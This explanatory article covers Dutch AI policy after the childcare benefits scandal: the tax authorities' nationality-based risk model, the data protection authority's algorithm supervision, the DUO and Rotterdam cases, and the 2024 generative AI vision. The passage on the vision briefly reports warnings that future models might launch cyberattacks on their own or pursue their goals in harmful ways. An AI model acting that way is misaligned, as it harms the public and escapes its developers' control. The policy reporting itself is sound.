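# Dutch AI policy after the childcare benefits scandal: the algorithm supervisor, the generative AI vision and the EU AI Act

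## The childcare benefits scandal and its risk-scoring algorithm, to 2021

In the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), Dutch authorities wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for supposed errors or fraud in their childcare benefit claims between about 2005 and 2019. From 2013 the tax authorities, which run the benefit, used a self-learning algorithm to pick some of the applications that staff would check by hand. For years one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The scandal brought down the cabinet in January 2021 and forms the background to much of what Dutch governments have since done about artificial intelligence (AI). They made the national privacy regulator the coordinator of algorithm supervision in 2023, presented a government-wide vision on generative AI in 2024, and took part in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. How much of this the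 scandal caused depends in part on how the algorithm affected parents.

### Pay first, check later

The benefit scheme dates from 2005. Parents who work or study get back part of what they pay for registered childcare, from 33.3 per cent at high incomes to 96 per cent at low ones, according to Amnesty International's study of the algorithm, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authorities pay an advance based on the information parents enter, then calculate the final entitlement after the year ends, and parents owe back any overpayment.

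Most of what outsiders know about the algorithm comes from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the independent Dutch data protection authority. The AP enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows a public body to process personal data only when necessary for a public task and requires it to do so fairly. In July 2020, the AP published its findings on the tax authorities in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report on the use of applicants' nationality. About 583,000 households received the benefit at the time. The AP notes that paying before checking was a political choice, and that it left a largely trust-based system open to abuse.

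From 2011 politicians pressed harder for fraud control, and the so-called Bulgarian fraud strengthened their case. A criminal group had brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, opened bank accounts for them and claimed benefits in their names. The Bulgarians then went home with some cash. The losses were about €10 million, according to a University of Antwerp account of the scandal. In 2013 the tax authorities set up a team to pursue the organisers of such schemes, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), and began to use the risk classification model. The team and the model are easy to confuse, and much of the argument over the algorithm's share of the blame depends on distinguishing them.

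### How the model scored an application

Programmers train a self-learning model on examples of applications that turned out correct and incorrect, instead of specifying what makes an application suspicious. The software identifies which features went with the incorrect ones, and the weights shift as staff add new examples. The Dutch model used a few dozen such features, or indicators, including the distance between the home and the childcare centre and the number of children.

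Training produced a scorecard, a table that assigned points to each value of each indicator. According to the AP's reconstruction, the model used the scorecard every month to give each application a risk score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 meant that the application closely resembled earlier incorrect ones, and only an application with points on several indicators could score that high. Staff manually checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. The tax authorities also described the cut-off differently, saying that in principle they checked every application above 0.8 and then added those with the next-highest scores. Applications that were not selected became formal decisions automatically.

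Selection could stop a parent's advance until an official had reviewed the file. The parent usually received a letter asking for evidence, but the official might instead telephone, invite the parent to the counter, or compare data without contacting the parent. The official could not see which indicators had produced the score. Amnesty International calls this a black box and objects that it left nobody able to explain or contest a selection. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer.

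The model used Dutch citizenship as a yes-or-no indicator. It counted someone with Dutch and Turkish nationality as Dutch, and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The director of the benefits division told the AP that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the risk score but could never produce a high score alone. On the May 2018 scorecard, the indicator's two values differed by nine points. The tax authorities have said that they used the indicator from 2013, but the AP could confirm this only from March 2016 because no one had documented the earlier training runs. The indicator was dropped in October 2018 because retraining had found that it no longer helped to predict errors. By law, a foreigner's entitlement depends on lawful residence, but no indicator on the scorecards measured that.

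Debates about such models often concern proxies, which are features that look neutral, such as a postcode, but correlate with a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. Deleting the characteristic from the inputs may therefore not end the unequal treatment. The tax authorities used nationality directly, but whether it was also a proxy for ethnicity is disputed. The AP found discrimination by nationality but could not establish that the tax authorities had processed data on ethnicity. Amnesty International argues in a companion document, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines*, that international human rights law treats shared nationality as one element of ethnicity, and that the model therefore amounted to ethnic profiling. The government replied to Amnesty in August 2021 that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to reconcile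 with what the Minister of Finance had conceded to the AP eleven months earlier, that non-Dutch applicants had been more likely to face a manual check and that this should never have happened.

### The discriminatory loop

Amnesty International argues that the model's design perpetuated officials' suspicions and so reinforced existing inequalities. Officials already tended to associate foreigners with fraud. The model compared each new application with those that officials had earlier classed as incorrect, and sent the closest matches back to officials, who saw a high score but no reasons for it. The University of Antwerp account describes how this bias would feed back into the model. Staff singled out foreigners for checks by hand, the results entered the historical data, and in the next round of training they would count as evidence that foreigners made more errors.

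The first half of this claim has support. The minister told the AP that the citizenship indicator entered the model because of findings in earlier checks, so human inspectors' choices did shape it. There is less evidence that the effect reinforced itself. Nobody has published a measurement of how far the manual checks moved the model's weights. A strong feedback loop would be expected to make citizenship a better predictor with each retraining, but by mid-2018 it had stopped predicting anything. The tax authorities attribute the change to better public information and an improved application form. These facts fit a weak loop, or one outweighed by other improvements, better than a runaway one.

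### Losing the whole benefit over a small gap

The rule on recovery made the checks disastrous for parents. The tax authorities read article 26 of the act on income-dependent schemes (Awir) to mean that a parent who could not account for the full cost of childcare had no right to any of the benefit. A parent could lose all of it over a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of their own contribution.

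In a hypothetical case, a low-income family has childcare costs of €10,417 in a year. The state pays 96 per cent of this, or €10,000, and the family cannot prove that it paid the remaining €417. A proportional rule would recalculate the benefit as 96 per cent of the €10,000 in costs that the family can prove, which is €9,600, and reclaim €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family must repay the full €10,000, which is 25 times as much.

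Under a further rule, the tax authorities added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" if officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent had to repay more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. They did not check whether the finding was true. Amnesty International reports that these parents could then no longer repay in instalments. Poorer families were affected more often because they had received more benefit. The average repayment demand was between €27,500 and €30,000, according to the University of Antwerp.

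The courts could have stopped this years earlier. The highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, upheld the strict reading of the law several times and abandoned it only in October 2019.

The CAF team came to suspect many parents for reasons that had little to do with the model. Its inquiries began with a signal from the police, a municipal health service or another part of the tax authorities. Typically, the signal concerned a childcare agency where hours did not add up, one childminder had too many children, or a series of logins for different people came from a single IP address. Staff then pulled data on the parents linked to that signal, including their nationality. One signal concerned 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, and the team then investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The team sometimes looked up the model's risk scores to see whether a group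 contained many high ones, but the tax authorities told the AP that the team never used the model to choose its cases.

The Dutch tax authorities also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which was separate from the risk classification model. Staff recorded people they suspected of fraud in it and consulted it.

### The official reckoning

The AP's investigation began with a tip in April 2017 that the tax authorities were keeping lists of Dutch applicants' second nationalities and checking non-Dutch applicants more often. Three months later the tax authorities denied both. In April 2019 the director of the benefits division admitted that one denial had been wrong and the other incomplete. When the AP presented its report, its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authorities had misled the investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek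 van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

On 25 November 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million for three practices that failed the GDPR's necessity test. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) applies the test in two steps. The intrusion must be proportionate to its purpose, and no less intrusive means may be reasonably available.

- The tax authorities stored the second nationalities of Dutch citizens until 30 June 2020. In January of that year their system still held 110,000 such records.
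- They used nationality in the risk classification model, at least from March 2016 to October 2018.
- They used nationality in the search for organised fraud, at least from the start of 2016 to February 2019.

The AP also found that using nationality in the model and in the fraud searches was discriminatory and therefore unfair. The minister had accepted all the findings. In April 2022 the AP imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over the blacklist.

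A parliamentary committee of inquiry, appointed in July 2020, published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), on 17 December that year, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authorities had wrongly accused of fraud.

Nobody has a reliable count of the victims. Amnesty International found from government figures that 42,000 parents had come forward by mid-2021 and 19,000 of them had received €30,000 or more. Officials had finished nearly all the full reviews by the start of 2026, according to a government progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). But in June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the process, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least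 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, that would be €600 million or more. The ministry did not expressly deny this, but said it could not reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The cabinet has no plans to reclaim the money.

The money set aside for the whole operation is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027 but may miss that date. In September 2026, the foundation that handles many of the claims for additional damages was settling about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).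 The state's liability may still grow, because a court in The Hague has held it liable for harm suffered by one affected parent's children, in a judgment published on 25 November 2026. Three members of parliament have put questions to the government about the judgment (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### How much of the harm was the algorithm's?

Amnesty International, the model's sharpest critic, describes it as a "small but important" part of the affair, alongside harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and ruthless recovery of payments. The organisation says it does not know how many people the model harmed, because parents' files did not record why the system had selected them.

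A rough upper estimate is 8,400 selections, assuming staff took 100 applications a month from the model throughout the seven years from 2013 to 2019. Some of those parents would have been selected twice, and others would have passed the check. The number could be higher if the 0.8 threshold often produced more than 100 cases a month. Still, 8,400 is a fifth of the 42,000 parents who had come forward by mid-2021, and the scandal's earliest cases predate the model by years.

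The University of Antwerp account gives automation a larger role. It describes software that found the slightest mistake and cut off the allowance, with no official assessing the case afterwards. The AP's account is better supported. It interviewed staff, inspected the systems and found that officials reviewed the selected applications by hand. That review offered little protection, though, when the reviewer did not know why an application had been selected.

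If the tax authorities had chosen applications for their monthly checks at random, parents with a missing signature would still have lost their entire allowance, though fewer of them would have been foreigners. If the authorities had kept the model but applied a proportional recovery rule, the selected parents would have faced a delayed payment and, in many cases, a debt of a few hundred euros. This suggests that the recovery rule caused most of the financial ruin. The model helped determine which parents were affected, and its use wronged non-Dutch applicants whether or not they ended up in debt. An algorithm supervisor could have caught the citizenship indicator, as the AP eventually did with ordinary data protection powers, more than three years after the tip. But it would have had no power over Article 26 or the court rulings that upheld the strict reading of it.

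## The data protection authority as algorithm supervisor, from 2023

By the end of 2021, Dutch politicians wanted a supervisor that would look for harmful algorithms across government and business. They gave the job to the data protection authority (AP), which set up a new department with €1 million but got no new power to impose fines.

### From SyRI to the coalition agreement

A court had already stopped one welfare algorithm before the scandal brought down the cabinet. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) let government agencies and municipalities pool data on residents to flag possible benefit and tax fraud, and officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted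 that a state may use new technology against fraud, but found that the law did not balance this aim fairly against the intrusion, because the state had not disclosed how the risk model worked and nobody outside could check it for bias. The government did not appeal.

The ruling ended SyRI but did not assign anyone to find similar systems. In 2021 Stephan van Baarle, a member of parliament for Denk, proposed a motion to have government algorithms checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. The coalition agreement of 15 December 2021 repeated those three terms and added an algorithm supervisor to oversee the checks. The agreement's budget annex assigned the supervisor's funding to the data protection authority (AP).

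The passage in the agreement gives no reason for the plan, but Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, gave one a year later in the design letter for the new supervisor, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). She named the childcare benefits scandal and recruitment software that shut out some applicants as two well-known examples of serious trouble with algorithms. She also cited government auditors, who had found that officials often set no clear requirements for an algorithm before building it. The ministry's outside advisers, Nas and Ouburg (2022), wrote more bluntly in *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht* that the decision to set up a supervisor quickly was a direct result of the public outcry over the scandal.

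There is good evidence for their view. In 2019 the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners told the interior ministry that existing regulators had all the legal powers they needed over government algorithms, and advised against a separate supervisor for the time being. Two years later the coalition parties decided otherwise. But the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and that law would have obliged the Netherlands to appoint AI supervisors anyway. The scandal probably explains why the Dutch started early and put discrimination by government bodies first, but it is a weaker explanation for why they have an AI supervisor at all.

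### Three tasks and no casting vote

The AP placed the work in its algorithm coordination department (*Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes*, DCA), which started in January 2023. Its three tasks under the design letter are to identify risks that cut across sectors, help regulators work together, and promote joint guidance on what the rules require.

DCA staff look for patterns in signals from other regulators, interest groups and researchers, then publish what they find and pass it on to bodies that can act. A sectoral regulator may then open an investigation under its own law, or a ministry may change its policy. Nas and Ouburg counted at least 22 regulators with a stake in algorithms, including the financial markets authority for trading software and the health inspectorate for hospitals. Many of them now meet in an Algorithm and AI Chamber. The AP told the Senate in *Democratische beheersing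 van algoritmes en AI* that the chamber had met more than ten times between May 2023 and February 2025. The guidance is meant for cases where several sets of rules apply to one system and its owner needs a single explanation of them.

The DCA cannot overrule anyone. Members of parliament asked in February 2023 whether the AP had the final say on algorithms, and Van Huffelen replied in a letter of 24 May 2023 that it did not. If a care provider's algorithm processes patients' data, both the health inspectorate and the AP may have the power to act, and the two have to agree on who does what.

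The AP's older powers come from data protection law. Under the GDPR it can investigate, order an organisation to stop processing data, and impose fines, as it did with the tax authorities. Those powers apply to an algorithm only if it processes personal data. The DCA also covers algorithms that do not process personal data, but for those it can only warn, advise and refer.

It does not handle complaints either. Experts whom the ministry consulted in November 2022 opposed a new complaints desk because of the cost and because people already faced a confusing number of desks. They preferred to strengthen the existing regulators. Someone who suspects that an algorithm singled them out must still work out which regulator to approach, although the DCA's tasks for 2024 included an inventory of the desks.

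The budget started small and grew on a fixed schedule. Nas and Ouburg estimated that €1 million would pay for 6.5 full-time staff. At that rate, later budgets suggest the department's possible size, though not its actual headcount.

| Year | DCA budget | Full-time staff this could pay for at 2022 rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €1.0 million | 6.5 |
| 2024 | €2.0 million | 13 |
| 2025 | €3.0 million | about 20 |
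| From 2026 | €3.6 million a year | about 23 |

The AP also receives €2.61 million a year, from 2023, to supervise algorithms under data protection law. This money is more directly linked to the scandal, because it comes from a programme of improvements that followed the parliamentary inquiry into childcare benefits. In 2023 it was more than two and a half times the DCA's budget. Nas and Ouburg warned that the DCA's first-year money would not visibly improve supervision, since most of it would go to building knowledge and cooperation.

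### The algorithm register and the IAMA

A supervisor that depends on signals needs to know which algorithms exist. In a House of Representatives debate on the subject in February 2023, Van Huffelen could not say how many high-risk algorithms the government used, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. In December 2022 she had launched a public register in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. It began with about a hundred entries. It had more than 235 by December 2023, according to the interior ministry's progress letter of that month, and about 700 by February 2025.

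Only 25 of those 700 entries described high-risk AI systems. The AP linked the low number to uncertainty over which algorithms meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Registration was also voluntary, so an agency could leave out an algorithm that might embarrass it. Van Huffelen wanted any legal duty to register to be consistent with the AI Act, which was still under negotiation.

The Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA) is meant to catch problems earlier. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry in 2021. Officials, lawyers and data specialists use it to discuss why they want the algorithm, what data it will use, how staff will act on its output, and which fundamental rights it affects. If the tax authorities had held such a discussion in 2013, someone there would at least have had to justify the citizenship indicator in writing.

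The House asked the government to make a human rights assessment compulsory before officials use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. Van Huffelen again chose to wait for the AI Act. From December 2027, that law will require some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using high-risk AI, and in August 2026 the AP urged them to start preparing (Monterie, 2026, *AP waarschuwt*).

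### What the AP has reported

The AP publishes its findings in a risk report about every six months. It presented the first, *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023), as preliminary because it had no overview of the algorithms in use. It found growing awareness of the risks but few mature or compulsory tools to control them. It advised organisations that doubted their own controls to be cautious about using algorithms at all. It wanted government bodies to identify their high-risk algorithms by mid-2024 and called for a legal duty to register them. It cautioned against relying on the AI Act alone, since makers of many high-risk systems would assess their own products and the rules would not become binding for years.

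The second edition, in December 2023, also called for a national plan to bring algorithms under control by 2030. The third, *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), covered chatbots and elections, local democracy, and the use of random samples alongside profiling. Random samples matter because of the feedback problem in the childcare benefit model. They show how often people the model ranks as low-risk make mistakes, and they provide training data not shaped by officials' suspicions.

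For the chapter on local democracy, the AP surveyed 85 municipal organisations. Many had only a limited idea of how many algorithms they used. Fewer than one in ten local audit offices had investigated algorithms in the previous five years, and many could afford only one or two investigations a year on any subject. The AP has since asked for compulsory audits of risky algorithms, including simple ones that fall outside the AI Act.

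The fourth edition, in February 2025, warned about chatbots used for friendship or mental health support, and the fifth, that summer, examined software said to recognise emotions. The sixth, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), appeared in February 2026 and concentrated on recruitment, the other example in Van Huffelen's design letter. Some employers use online games to filter applicants, and it is unclear to outsiders how these predict job performance. In one case, the employer saw more detailed results than the candidate, who could hardly contest a judgement without seeing its basis. The AP asked the incoming cabinet to invest in the register and in regulators, and to make registration compulsory for public bodies soon.

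These reports also rate how well the country controls AI, and the ratings for supervision have worsened. An earlier edition rated the legal framework and powers for supervising AI as on course. In summer 2025 the AP said they needed attention, and by February 2026 it called progress insufficient. It gave the same rating, its lowest, to technical standards, registration and learning from incidents, bringing the total to four of nine indicators, up from two six months earlier. The AP has a stake in these ratings because it would gain from more powers and money, but the delays it describes in appointing and funding AI Act supervisors were real.

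Some of the AP's warnings concern a single product or trade. On 12 February 2026 it warned of serious security risks in AI agents such as OpenClaw, an experimental assistant that can act on its own in a user's apps and accounts. An agent with broad access to these can expose private data or let an attacker take over an account. State Secretary Aerdts supported the warning in her answers to *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (2026) and advised against using such agents on systems that hold confidential data.

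In October the AP addressed debt collectors' use of AI after questioning a sample of agencies. They use it to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and the internet, including social media, for information about debtors. The AP saw a risk of wrong decisions and unequal treatment, and board member Katja Mur said an error can cost someone a lot of money, as Nieuws.nl reported in *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). The AP wants a human to be accountable for each important decision.

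### Two tests: DUO and Rotterdam

The student finance agency, DUO, pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used an algorithm to help choose which of them to check for fraud. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived close to their parents. Staff used the scores to help decide whom to visit at home.

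None of the three criteria refers to origin, but students with a migration background are more often in vocational education and more often live near their parents. The criteria therefore worked as proxies for origin, which made the discrimination harder to see than in the childcare benefit model, where citizenship was an explicit indicator.

Journalists from Investico, NOS op 3 and *De Groene Amsterdammer* found the pattern in June 2023 by asking lawyers about their clients. About 97 per cent of the accused students those lawyers represented had a migration background. This figure covers only students who hired a lawyer, so it does not measure how skewed the selection itself was. But in 2024 the organisation Algorithm Audit used data from Statistics Netherlands to confirm that DUO had disproportionately selected students with a non-European migration background.

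The education minister stopped the algorithm within days of the journalists' story. In its first risk report, the AP concluded that public awareness was high but that government bodies' internal checks were not yet reliable. In November 2024 it found the selection discriminatory and unlawful under data protection law. The government apologised and set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

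Rotterdam's model was more complicated. From 2017 the city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to decide whose benefits to re-examine. The consultancy Accenture had built the first version, a machine-learning model that the city trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. It combined 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' notes on how people came across. When Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* obtained and tested the model in 2023, they found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch pushed scores up. The test measured how the model treated different profiles, so it could not establish how many people the city had wrongly investigated.

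Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after the city's own audit office warned earlier that year that inputs such as language could lead to biased results.

The DCA cannot be blamed for missing Rotterdam's model, which the city abandoned more than a year before the department existed. DUO is a fairer test, though a harsh one for a department that was six months old and had money for six or seven people. In both cases the discovery depended on outsiders obtaining evidence, and the body that ran the algorithm decided whether to stop. The AP contributed at DUO afterwards, through its older powers. Local auditors did well in Rotterdam, which makes it more worrying that so few of their colleagues elsewhere have looked at algorithms.

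### Wolfsen, his successor and the money

Aleid Wolfsen, a former mayor of Utrecht, chaired the AP from 2016 and was its public face during the scandal and the DCA's first years. Under him the AP argued that it needed about €100 million a year to do its work. He also worried about who controls the government's technology. In June 2026, after President Trump asked the American company Anthropic to block foreign access to its most advanced models, Wolfsen said in an interview that an American president could bring half the Dutch government to a standstill overnight, according to NPO Radio 1's report.

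Geert Potjewijd succeeded him on 1 August 2026 (Meijer and Brand, *New chair of the Netherlands' DPA*, 2026). His term is five years and the cabinet can renew it once. DutchNews reported in *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP* (2026) that he had spent 27 years at a law firm and had defended companies such as Meta and TikTok in privacy cases. Critics think this background damages the AP's credibility, while others value his knowledge of the field. The day before he started, Amnesty International and the digital rights group Bits of Freedom asked him in their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026) to put more effort into enforcement.

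The budget of the data protection authority (AP) for 2027 is €56.8 million, €3.1 million less than in 2026, and it is due to fall to €49.4 million by 2030, according to Monterie (2026), in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*. The AP already struggles to handle privacy complaints on time. Sandra Molenaar, director of the consumers' association, called the cut incomprehensible at a time when AI and data breaches demand a stronger regulator. The 2027 budget is still €3.8 million higher than the government had planned a year earlier. The AP's algorithm department, the DCA, receives €3.6 million, about 6 per cent of the AP's 2026 budget, so doubling its funding would cost slightly more than the 2027 cut saves.

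The complaint about powers had already come up in March 2023, when Renske Leijten, a Socialist member of parliament, argued in *Motie van het lid Leijten* (2023) that the AP had become an "expertise centre" on algorithms instead of a supervisor. Van Huffelen had rejected a similar charge a month before, telling the House that the AP was no toothless watchdog. She pointed to its 2021 fine against the tax authorities and said the AI Act would strengthen its position. She later noted that other regulators could already act too, such as the consumer authority when an algorithm misleads customers.

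Her example shows that the AP can punish unlawful use of personal data, but it does not answer Leijten, because the AP imposed the fine under the GDPR before the DCA existed. Fines have also not been enough to make the tax authorities comply with data protection rules. In November 2026 the AP reported that they failed ten of twelve data protection checks, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). They could not show meaningful human involvement in decisions that used algorithms, and they did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection. A spokesperson for the tax authorities said it would take several more years to get data protection right everywhere.

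## The generative AI vision of January 2024 and what came of it

The algorithm supervisor grew out of worries about software that scores people. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text on request. Dutch politicians then also had to think about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or computer code. A year later more than 1.5 million people in the Netherlands were estimated to be using it. In January 2024 the government sent the House of Representatives a vision on the technology, one of the first in the EU.

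### Who wrote it and why

The Tweede Kamer (the House) had asked for the vision in a motion adopted in April 2023. The House's record shows that Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 was at first the only signatory, and that Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD signed an amended version before the vote. Both parties were in government. In the adopted text, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) asked for a single vision on the use, potential and risks of new AI products. They argued that development was speeding up, that some products could already be of great value in government work, and that AI carried risks, certainly within government. They did not mention the childcare benefits scandal.

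From June to November 2023, officials held consultation sessions with people from healthcare, public administration, transport and other fields. A sounding board included employers, a trade union, the police and the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. On 6 September, ministers met at the Catshuis, the prime minister's official residence, to discuss how the country could become a responsible testing ground for generative AI. Later that month, Prime Minister Rutte asked a member of parliament to hold back his motion for a broad analysis of AI until the vision appeared, according to Computable.

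The interior ministry also commissioned a study from the Rathenau Institute, which researches the effects of technology on society. Its researchers warned in December 2023 that current and announced policy, including the AI Act, might well not be enough to address the risks of generative AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands formulates vision to address risks of GenAI*.

Three cabinet members signed the letter to the House: Alexandra van Huffelen for digitalisation, Micky Adriaansens for economic affairs and Robbert Dijkgraaf for education. English texts often call Van Huffelen a minister, as the Government of the Netherlands did in its launch statement. She was a state secretary, a rank below minister, and signed under that title in the Dutch letter published by the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties.

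From January 2020 to January 2022, Van Huffelen was state secretary for benefits and customs at the finance ministry, where she was responsible for compensating the parents affected by the scandal. Aukje de Vries took over that post when Van Huffelen moved to digitalisation. Van Huffelen held the digitalisation post until July 2024, and Zsolt Szabó succeeded her.

At the launch, Van Huffelen said the government was unwilling to leave the country's social and economic security to big technology companies. Adriaansens wanted more investment so that Europe could catch up with Asia and the United States, and Dijkgraaf stressed talent and supercomputers. The vision combines all three aims, and much of the later criticism was that it did not choose between them.

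### Tenfold growth and advanced AI

In *The government-wide vision on Generative AI of the Netherlands*, the Dutch government expected rapid progress. It cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train generative models was growing fourfold a year and that algorithmic efficiency was growing 2.5-fold. At that rate of efficiency growth, developers can get the same result a year later with 40 per cent of the computing power.

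If developers use four times the computing power each year and each unit achieves 2.5 times as much, effective computing power grows tenfold a year (4 × 2.5). Over three years at that pace, it would grow a thousandfold. Effective computing power measures what goes into training, so a tenfold increase does not necessarily make a model ten times as capable. The ministers concluded more cautiously that models would become much more proficient as developers scaled them up.

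The generative AI vision also took seriously some risks that European policy papers still rarely discussed at the time. It warned that future models might carry out cyberattacks on their own or help someone make a dangerous virus. It also said that developers could not verify that a model had properly absorbed the goals they gave it, and that a system might pursue its goals in harmful ways.

The ministers responded mostly through diplomacy. The Dutch foreign ministry was to argue internationally for audits of advanced models before deployment, and for rules on releasing the weights of large models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The ministers believed the Netherlands could not regulate these matters alone.

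The position on weights is in tension with another Dutch policy, "open source, unless", under which government bodies prefer open software. Outsiders can inspect an open model, but they can also remove its protections against racist or illegal use. The ministers said that transparency should not compromise safety, but did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer should keep the weights private.

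At home, they promised to follow forecasts of AI capabilities, naming Epoch AI and the forecasting platform Metaculus as examples. They were also considering an advisory body at the highest level that could alert the cabinet to important developments.

### The four principles

The ministers organised their aims under four principles.

- **Safety.** The government would work in Europe to limit misuse, invest in resilience against cyberattacks, and argue for safety rules through the OECD and the United Nations. It would also study slower effects on society, so that these would not "befall us" as those of social media had.
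- **Equity.** It should be clear who is liable when a model causes harm. The government encouraged regular tests for discrimination and promised to set conditions on the origin of training data when buying systems. It also wanted fair pay and working conditions for the people who label data for AI companies.
- **Human welfare and autonomy.** The government would support useful medical applications, but wanted a public debate about where AI should not replace human contact. It wanted workers to keep control over the content of their work, and effective enforcement of the EU ban on manipulative website designs.
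- **Sustainability and prosperity.** The government would promote competition and the use of AI in sectors short of staff. It promised not to use the technology where it does great harm to people or the planet.

These commitments vary in strength. A buyer can write conditions on training data into a contract, and an auditor can check whether the buyer did so. The promise about great harm is harder to test, because the ministers set no threshold and acknowledged that there was no standard method for measuring AI's effect on the climate.

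### How much the vision owes to the scandal

The vision never mentions the childcare benefits scandal. The nearest link is a footnote in the chapter on supervision, which refers to the 2022 letter on the data protection authority's algorithm department. In that letter, Van Huffelen cited the scandal as an example of what can go wrong.

Several concerns in the generative AI vision had also arisen in the childcare benefits scandal. The ministers warned that opaque models can conceal discrimination for long periods. In the scandal, the tax authorities had used citizenship in their risk model for years before the regulator established what the model did. The ministers also argued that nobody can check whether a procedure is fair without an explanation of how it works. Benefits officials had seen high risk scores without the reasons for them. The ministers also wanted regular checks on whether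 regulators had enough knowledge, staff and money.

This is weak evidence that the scandal shaped the vision. The OECD and UNESCO had already adopted recommendations on AI with much the same values, and the EU was completing a law based on them. The immediate cause was ChatGPT, and governments without a benefits scandal were responding to it too. Van Huffelen's experience may have affected the emphasis, but the text does not show whether it did.

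The vision's scope also had little to do with the scandal. The ministers deliberately concentrated on generative AI and distinguished it from task-specific systems. The risk classification model only scored benefit applications, so it would have fallen outside the vision. Dutch policy dealt with such models mainly through the algorithm register, human rights assessments and the AI Act.

### Six lines of action, with and without money

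The ministers sorted their plans into six lines of action. Actions already under way or newly decided had funding. The ministers would only explore others, and in the Government of the Netherlands' *Cover letter for the (government-wide) vision on generative AI* (2024) they left decisions about carrying out and funding these to the next government. They had little choice, since the cabinet had resigned in July 2023 and was serving as a caretaker.

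| Line of action | Funded work, for example | Exploration only, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborate | Trials in public services | A coordinator for public dialogue |
| Monitor developments | A study of AI's effects on work | A top-level advisory body |
| Shape and apply laws | Preparing for the AI Act | None listed |
| Increase knowledge and skills | Courses and a guide for officials | A knowledge hub in central government |
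| Innovate | GPT-NL and the AI validation team | A public AI test facility |
| Supervise and enforce | Setting up AI Act supervision | None listed |

The largest sums came from programmes that already existed. The National Growth Fund was providing €204.5 million for AiNed, a public-private programme for AI research and use, and the economic affairs ministry had committed €13.5 million to the Dutch language model GPT-NL in November 2023. The vision therefore did more to give existing spending a common purpose than to increase it. The ministers considered existing policy largely suited to generative AI, though the Rathenau Institute was less confident.

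### Parliament's objections

Members of the House sent written questions in February 2024. Van Huffelen answered them on 27 June, less than a week before the cabinet left office. The answers appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024).

GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the green and labour parties, complained that the ministers had listed opportunities and risks at length in the vision but often failed to choose between them. The ministers had written that whether an application turned out well depended on how it was developed and who used it. The alliance thought a vision should set out protections against undesirable uses. Van Huffelen replied that the AI Act required safe systems that respect fundamental rights, and that officials could check their own systems with the IAMA, the government's human rights assessment for algorithms. She explained how to control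 risky systems but largely left open which uses the government itself would refuse, so the criticism is mostly fair.

The alliance also wanted far-reaching regulation of the market before the government adopted the technology, and asked which applications ministries were already trying out. Van Huffelen promised details in the progress report. She added that the ministries had agreed to enter at least all their high-risk algorithms in the public register in 2025. In February 2026 the data protection authority still gave registration its lowest rating.

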